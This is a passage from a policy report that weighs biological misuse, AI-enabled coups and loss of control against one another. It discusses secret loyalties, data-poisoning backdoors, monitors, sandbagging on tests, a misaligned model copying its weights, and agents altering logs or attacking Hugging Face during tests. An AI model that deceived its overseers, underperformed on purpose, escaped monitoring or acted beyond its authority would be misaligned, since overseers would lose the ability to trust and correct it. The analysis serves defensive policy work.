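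*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists assisting fraud among the alignment failures of frontier models that work as autonomous agents. If a fraudster asked for the help, it is also misuse, and the developer has to remove the customer as well as fix the model.

Secret loyalties are harder to classify. An auditor who finds a hidden goal in a model may be unable to tell from its behaviour whether an executive planted the goal or training produced it by accident. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat both cases as part of one problem, keeping models free of secret or unauthorised changes. They list four kinds of actor who might make such changes: states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. A misaligned model that helped to build its successor could give it the same goals, much as an executive could give it a secret loyalty. Banerjee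 and Aarne think current models probably can't do this yet, and consider states the most likely attackers.

Knowing that a person planted a hidden loyalty does help defenders. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an attacker outside the training process has to get in through channels that the defenders control, and is likely to leave traces there. In one experiment, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that a planted loyalty serves a particular person or group, which gives defenders something to look for, although researchers have already trained open-weight models to have loyalties that auditors miss when they examine only the models' outputs.

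These advantages shrink as the attack gets more sophisticated. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge with full knowledge of how an attack on the training data worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model may need no trigger, because it can judge for itself what would help whoever it serves. Investigators then have no secret phrase to search for, and their task resembles finding an ordinary deceptive model. If the culprit also runs the company and controls its logs, investigators may have little other evidence.

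A misaligned system might also use a pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapons project, buying biological materials or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous agent. The article focuses more on the risk that an AI agent will pursue a permitted goal by dangerous means than on the risk that it will set out to cause a plague. For example, an AI agent given broad instructions to speed up vaccine research might arrange risky experiments that nobody requested.

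Refusal training and the fear of prison would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped human control and was attempting a biological attack. But the system would need genetic material, a laboratory and somebody to do the work, so the physical defences against bioterrorism would still apply. Because the case involves both a loss of control and a biological attack, a government would need measures against each.

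A coup that relies on AI can also turn into a loss of control. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI loses the people who might have noticed that the AI was misleading him, and he can't easily replace them if most people oppose him. Once the AI runs his army and supplies most of his information, he rules only as long as it obeys. Its obedience during the coup is some evidence that it will keep obeying, but an AI that obeyed only while a human figurehead was useful to it would behave the same way at first.

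This case suits Ngo's proposal best, because nobody, including the leader, may know whether he or the AI is in charge. Before the coup, the distinction hardly matters, because off-switches and limits on command would hinder both the leader and a disloyal AI. Afterwards, it matters a good deal to other countries, which can threaten a dictator or bargain with him but can't rely much on his promises if the AI decides whether to keep them.

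In a state bioweapons programme, the state clearly intends the harm. It has skilled scientists, can make its own DNA, and can train a model without safeguards. Ngo suggests that this might reverse the usual policy on open-weight models, because the state will have good models anyway and releasing the weights could mainly help everyone else defend themselves. This seems to overlook that the release would also help terrorists, and that a country under attack needs vaccine factories as well as a model. But he is right that calling the case "misuse" gives little guidance on what to do. Treaties, inspections and the threat of retaliation matter more here than refusal training.

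Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* in effect makes the same division by listing AI-enhanced bioweapons both under war and under the decay of a society in which small groups have cheap weapons. This supports dividing misuse further, but not merging it with misalignment. Ngo's own category also has a gap. A government that builds a pathogen to deter its neighbours may only want to keep the power it has, and a lone killer may not want power at all, so neither is clearly "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways".

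### Losing influence without a culprit

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that needs neither a hostile person nor a disobedient AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well off. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more efficiently than people did. Losses of influence in one system then spread to the others, until people no longer control enough resources to look after themselves.

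The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI does the work, most of that money no longer goes to workers. A company that has people make its decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have reason to follow it. In the milder version, people get richer but have less say in the economy, while in the worse version, AI-run businesses also outbid them for land and energy.

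Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if voters noticed the problem and made the government step in, this would move the problem rather than solve it. A government that taxes AI companies and supports its citizens would have the "resource curse" that worries Forethought, and its citizens would also depend on it for everything. A remedy for gradual disempowerment could therefore make AI-enabled authoritarianism more likely.

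The argument is mostly theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of their leverage. The argument is also as much a prediction about politics as about AI, because it requires voters to repeatedly fail to protect themselves while they still have some power to do so. That could happen, since each country would fear falling behind the others.

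Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective describes gradual loss of control better than either misuse or misalignment does. Every AI system involved may do what its owner asks, so there may be no faulty model to retrain. "Misaligned coalition" also fits poorly, because the companies and ministries involved may all act lawfully and without trying to seize power. Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work has to happen downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

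Other writers had already noticed that intent is a poor guide to such cases. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines AI giving a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. According to *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit, and calling the result an accident makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment as misuse. This assigns blame fairly, but it groups a careless company with a terrorist, even though making them pay for the harm they cause may change the company's behaviour and is unlikely to change the terrorist's.

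Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example through AI's share of GDP and its share of major corporate decisions. They also suggest human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

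### Would the measure still work if the AI formed the intention?

One way to test Ngo's proposal is to ask whether measures designed against hostile people would work equally well against a hostile AI. If a measure would, the people choosing it don't need the distinction his opponents draw between the two.

Securing a model's weights is the measure that best serves all three priorities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who steals the weights is effectively in the developer's position and can retrain the model as they like. A terrorist could remove the safeguards, and a foreign ruler could make the model loyal to him. If a misaligned model copied its own weights elsewhere, its developer could no longer shut it down. The same security measures obstruct all three. Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to access the weights on their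 own authority, with staff doing their ordinary work through interfaces that the company can harden against attack.

An attacker may want to change a model instead of stealing it, so security involves more than secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne think this danger gets too little attention. They cite Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Filtering training data addresses that threat. An attacker could also train a corrupted model separately and swap it for the real one, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved version and check where it came from. Both defences apply whether the attacker is a spy, an employee or another model.

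Even so, weight security has gaps. Senior executives can often override it. A misaligned model may also do damage without copying its weights elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. And if AI writes the security software, a misaligned model could be helping to write the software meant to contain it.

Monitoring how a model is used can guard against loss of control as well as bioweapons misuse, but it needs some changes. A company that monitors only its customers will miss what AI agents do in its own tests. The monitor is often an AI too. There is no obvious reason it would help a terrorist, but it might share the faults of the model it monitors. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

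Incident reporting works whether a person or a misaligned AI caused the harm, as long as the duty to report depends on what happened, such as a break-in at another company or an unauthorised copy of a model. In the first few days, nobody may know whether a person directed the AI agent involved. The California and New York laws make reporting harder because some incidents count only if the model deceived its developer, and the developer may have to investigate that before it knows whether to report. A chief executive who had secretly built loyalty to themselves into a model would keep quiet, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers. A misaligned agent might alter the records, so the company needs logs that its agents can't change.

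Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call outside evaluation a "uniform improvement", a measure that plausibly reduces the risk of either misuse or takeover without raising the other. Other uniform improvements include clearer liability, checks on customers, less racing between developers, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rest on evidence that the model is unable to cause a given harm. If tests show that a model can't help make a weapon, it seems not to matter who might want one.

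A virology test assumes that the model is trying to do well. A misaligned model might fail on purpose, which a terrorist couldn't make it do. Evaluators who suspect a model of this need the same deep access to it as auditors looking for planted loyalties, so the distinction between misuse and loss of control matters here mainly for deciding how far to trust a result.

DNA synthesis screening checks the sequence being ordered, so it should flag a dangerous one whether the order comes from a terrorist or a rogue AI. Checks on the customer may work better against an AI, which has no laboratory or passport of its own, though it could steal an identity or hire someone. But a rogue AI could seize power without ordering DNA at all, while a terrorist who has settled on an engineered pathogen has far fewer alternatives.

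### When making an AI obedient makes it dangerous

Alignment is the hardest case for Ngo's proposal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that ignores their wishes. Methods that make an AI follow its operators therefore reduce the risk that it will take over, but plausibly raise the risk that its operators will misuse it. Training a model on human feedback makes it more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to a terrorist. A model that accepts outside correction will also accept it from anyone who gains control of it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in an early paper on Constitutional AI that their method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

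Aligning an AI to prevent loss of control doesn't have to make misuse more likely, because "aligned" leaves open whose goals the AI serves. If it serves only one company's board, everyone else is at risk. The group it serves could instead include everyone whose interests matter morally, which would leave nobody outside the group to harm. This resolves the trade-off in principle, but a developer or a thief could later retrain the model to serve a smaller group.

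Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI serves what its operators want now, from dynamic alignment, in which it serves whatever they come to want later. A statically aligned AI is harder to misuse over a long period because it won't follow its operators into a new plan, but it becomes misaligned as soon as their goals change for good reasons. A partly aligned AI could combine the dangers of misuse and misalignment if it obeyed well enough for someone to start a catastrophe but not well enough for anyone to stop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that much of this is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques.

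Ngo could reply that an AI and a dictator who controls it form a single misaligned coalition, and that the aim is to stop the coalition. But a developer still has to decide how readily the AI should obey, and that depends on whether the AI or the dictator is more likely to cause harm.

A government often doesn't need to distinguish misuse from loss of control when choosing measures. It can require companies to secure their model weights, keep reliable logs and report break-ins without first deciding whether people or AI systems are the greater threat. It does need the distinction when deciding how obedient a military model should be, how far to trust a model's test results, and whether to respond to an attack by arresting someone or recalling a model. When the attackers are human, it usually learns more by asking what they already control than by classifying their actions as misuse, since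 DNA screening can stop a lone terrorist but barely hinders a state. Looking for the source of a harmful intention doesn't help with gradual disempowerment, because there may be no such intention.

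## How the three risks are ranked against one another

A government has limited money and attention, so it has to decide which of the three risks to work on first. People who rank them disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a loss of control is, and partly about values, such as whether extinction is much worse than permanent tyranny.

### Six criteria

Most rankings start with probability and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an international risk management standard that recommends effort in proportion to expected harm, calculated as probability times severity.

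Ranking the risks is hard because the published probabilities describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's median specialist estimated that, with more capable AI, the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people would be 1.5% in a single year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the epidemic risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, which is closer to Hubinger's estimate. But extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

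Severity is even harder to compare when the harm isn't death. Most people under a permanent dictatorship would still be alive, and how bad their lives were would depend on the dictator. Someone who counts the people who might live in future centuries will give extinction much more weight than someone who counts only people alive today.

How reversible a harm is partly determines its severity, but it also affects how much a society can learn from its mistakes. Countries can recover from most epidemics and prepare better for the next one. Past tyrannies have fallen too, though one that relied on AI might not. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not correct the mistake.

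Ranking the nearest danger first can make sense if there will be time to deal with later ones afterwards, but not if a later one takes a long time to prepare for. DNA suppliers can introduce screening within a year or so, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to find an alignment method that works for superintelligence.

Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later. But a problem may be neglected because nobody can do much about it, so people who rank risks also consider tractability, or how far extra effort would reduce the danger. Biological misuse scores well on tractability because governments already know several useful things to do about it.

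### Caution or competition

*How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, traces many disagreements about priorities to two ways of looking at AI that could automate scientific research. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is that people build such AI too quickly and carelessly, and a "competition" frame, in which the main concern is which governments, companies and people get it first.

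The frames often lead to opposite recommendations. A cautious person wants rival powers to trust each other and investors to put less money into AI. Someone worried about competition wants to speed up the country or company they trust most, and often favours a tougher foreign policy.

Karnofsky ranks a future run by misaligned AI as the worst outcome. The second worst is a struggle between countries or coalitions that all have extremely advanced technology, which could end in war or with one person permanently in charge. A negotiated division of power would be better, and the best outcome would be a long period in which people decided together what they wanted before doing anything irreversible. He allows for exceptions, since a ruler who deliberately made people suffer could be worse than a misaligned AI.

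The relative importance of caution and of who builds the first superintelligence depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody can control it, whoever builds it. Then the choice of builder affects the outcome in only 5% of cases, and caution is far more important. If the chance is only 5%, the builder's intentions matter in the other 95% of cases. Between these extremes, alignment may be possible only for a careful developer, so the two concerns partly overlap. Amodei's plan to use export controls to buy time for safety fits this intermediate case.

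Experts disagreed widely in 2021 about the size of the existential risk from AI. Karnofsky cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, on the existential risk from too little technical safety research and from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. Some respondents put the risk below 5%, others above 95%, and the rest were spread in between.

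The incidents of 2026 narrow this range only a little. Ordinary precautions made OpenAI's models much less likely to attack other systems, but the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's deception was still serious.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but worries that people will overrate competition. Helping good people beat bad ones is more exciting than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good ones are. Speeding up a favoured company can also make its supporters rich.

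He lists some actions that should help under either frame, including alignment research and efforts to make governments more thoughtful and inclusive. Alignment research now looks like a less obvious choice because it can also make an AI easier to misuse. It still seems worth doing, but it helps most when someone also limits what operators can order the AI to do.

### Rival rankings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rank loss of control so far above the other two risks that those hardly count. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. In their view, it therefore makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, because neither would control it. They want an international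 ban on building superintelligence.

The argument for ranking loss of control above authoritarianism holds only if an advanced AI system is almost certain to be uncontrollable. If the chance is 10%, who builds the system still matters in nine cases out of ten, and a ban that strengthened a dictator would do real harm.

The evidence doesn't justify that certainty. Several researchers Hadshar interviewed in 2023 said that experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments. One said that intelligent critics often object that if they accepted such arguments, they would have to believe many other people with strange predictions. The Hugging Face intrusion has since provided much better evidence that training can produce dangerous behaviour, though not that every superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that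 conclusive evidence would arrive too late to be useful. That is a good reason to take precautions against a 10% risk, but not to raise the estimate to 95%.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, considers AI-enabled coups about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. He has argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI ruling it. His case for working on coups doesn't depend on this, because he thinks their neglect would justify the work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. When the two are equally likely, he is right if an extra researcher can reduce the chance of a coup by more than ten times as much as the chance of an AI takeover.

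Coups seem less neglected if one counts the courts, legislatures and professional armies that already do a great deal to prevent them. But few people work on secret loyalties or on whom a military AI should obey. Davidson's argument is strongest for these newer problems, which the main AI laws do not cover.

A more awkward objection also assumes that a coup is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover is 20% likely and would destroy everything of value, while a coup would destroy a tenth of it but prevent the takeover by ending the race between developers. On average, a fifth of everything of value would be lost without the coup and only a tenth with it, so preventing the coup would be a mistake. The argument is weakest where it claims that a coup would make people safer from AI, since a coup that relies on AI can itself turn into a loss of control, and the race with other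 countries may continue. Still, anyone who thinks an AI takeover is much worse than a coup has to check that each measure against coups doesn't make a takeover more likely.

Davidson's ranking also carries a political danger. A leader who is convinced that someone will use AI to seize power may decide to make sure it is his own side. Audits and limits that apply to every faction are a safer response than putting trusted allies in charge of AI companies.

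The case for putting biological misuse first is more practical. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers AI-assisted bioweapons feasible in the near term, relatively cheap to develop and hard to regulate. It thinks software that helps design them may be a more urgent concern than autonomous drones, which still need a lot of hardware. Researchers can also measure how much a model helps a novice with bioweapons, and governments can act before anyone knows what goals a superintelligence would have. Better screening and outbreak detection would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

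The Center on Long-Term Risk's own ranking only partly supports this. The Center puts war first among misuse risks, so it is concerned about states, which DNA screening barely hinders, as well as lone terrorists. How easily a risk can be measured does not show how large it is. Governments may give biological weapons too much attention simply because they have tests and agencies for them. The 2025 laboratory trial also found little benefit to novices.

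The biology-first position is more convincing as advice about what to do first than as a claim about which danger is greatest. A country can require screening now and still devote most of its later effort to alignment. The position becomes harmful if officials assume that solving the biological problem means they have dealt with AI risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rank policies rather than risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They would put resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, ahead of restrictions on who may have powerful AI. They argue that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them fails. Resilience is useful under many forecasts,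 so governments can invest in it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

This approach to uncertainty is attractive and fits biological risk well, but it works less well for harms that leave no time to recover. Slow adoption by businesses also gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor hope if the danger arises inside an AI company, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Surveys that compare the risks

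Large surveys of AI researchers often cover catastrophe in general, so they are little help in ranking its causes. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The median had been 5% in the previous year's survey. The question covered both an AI-designed plague and a loss of control, without separating them. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied.

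Saeri and colleagues' survey is more useful because it covers 24 risks separately. Between September and November 2025, they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

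If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the centralisation of power and about 17% from misalignment. With "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the figures fell to 12%, 11% and 9%.

These results don't establish a ranking. The 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and for centralised power (12.1% to 24.8%) mostly overlap. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of experts, each of which may be especially worried about its own subject.

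The categories are also much broader than the three risks in this report. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes computer viruses and autonomous weapons as well as pathogens, and a $100 billion cyberattack would count as a catastrophe just as a plague would. Centralisation of power includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without a coup. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case risks with equal scores would differ greatly in severity.

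Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Centralised power came second, with 23.5%.

The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret. Misalignment fell by eight points and centralised power by seven, but proportionally all three risks fell by similar amounts, roughly two-fifths to a half. The experts may have thought the risks about equally easy to reduce, or applied a similar discount to all of them. The survey had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so it doesn't measure tractability.

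National security staff put misuse further ahead. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. About 72% placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security, compared with 39% for people gradually handing decisions to AI. Those who discussed biological and chemical weapons warned that AI was making misuse easier more quickly than defences could improve.

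The same people gave a surprisingly high median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They may have included failures that people could later correct, or seen foreign adversaries as more central to their jobs. The survey closed a few days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the ranking might be different now.

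The four threats these practitioners chose most often do not include a domestic seizure of power. A ban on AI in mass surveillance was the least popular of the limits they considered, though 52% supported it. Most of the practitioners had government experience, so their answers are weak evidence that the danger is small, but these answers fit the pattern in official lists.

After the incident, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Misuse ranks ahead in all these comparisons, but none of them covers biological weapons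 separately, so they support the biology-first ranking less than they seem to.

### A worked example

An example shows how much a ranking can change with its assumptions. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2% for biological misuse, 5% for AI-enabled authoritarianism and 5% for loss of control. Suppose also that the three catastrophes are equally bad, and that a government can choose one of three measures that cost the same:

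- DNA synthesis screening cuts the biological risk by 40%, from 2% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points.
- A slowdown in AI development cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, but raises the authoritarian risk by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%. The net gain is 0.5 points.
- Better security for model weights cuts each risk by a tenth. The gain is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 points.

Weight security is the best choice overall, but an agency responsible for only one risk might never choose it. A biosecurity agency would prefer screening, which reduces the risk of bioweapons misuse four times as much as weight security does. An agency responsible only for loss of control would prefer the slowdown, which reduces that risk twice as much as weight security does but makes another risk worse.

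If the probability of losing control is *L*%, the slowdown gains 0.2*L* − 0.5 points and weight security gains 0.7 + 0.1*L*. The slowdown gains more than screening when *L* exceeds 6.5%, and more than weight security when *L* exceeds 12%. Two officials could agree about what each measure does and still choose differently because one puts *L* at 5% and the other at 15%.

Severity has the same effect, because the calculation multiplies it by probability. In the next table, each gain is the change in probability times a severity weight.

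| Severity of biological, authoritarian and loss-of-control catastrophes | Screening | Slowdown | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **1.2** |
| 3, 1, 1 | **2.4** | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.8 | **9.5** | 5.7 |
| 1, 10, 10 | 0.8 | 5.0 | **10.2** |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0.8 | −4.0 | **5.7** |

Someone who thinks losing control is ten times as bad as bioweapons misuse or permanent tyranny should choose the slowdown. If they think tyranny is as bad as losing control, weight security is again the better choice, because the tyranny risk that the slowdown adds now counts ten times as much. If they think only tyranny is ten times as bad, the slowdown does more harm than good.

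Costs could also change the order. If weight security cost four times as much as screening and the severities were equal, screening would do more for the same money. A government might also be able to afford both. Together they would gain 1.92 points, slightly less than the sum of 0.8 and 1.2, because weight security would have less biological risk left to reduce.

The least certain estimate is probably how much the slowdown would increase the risk of authoritarianism. If the slowdown raised that risk by a fifth instead of a tenth, it would have no net benefit if the risks are treated as equally severe.
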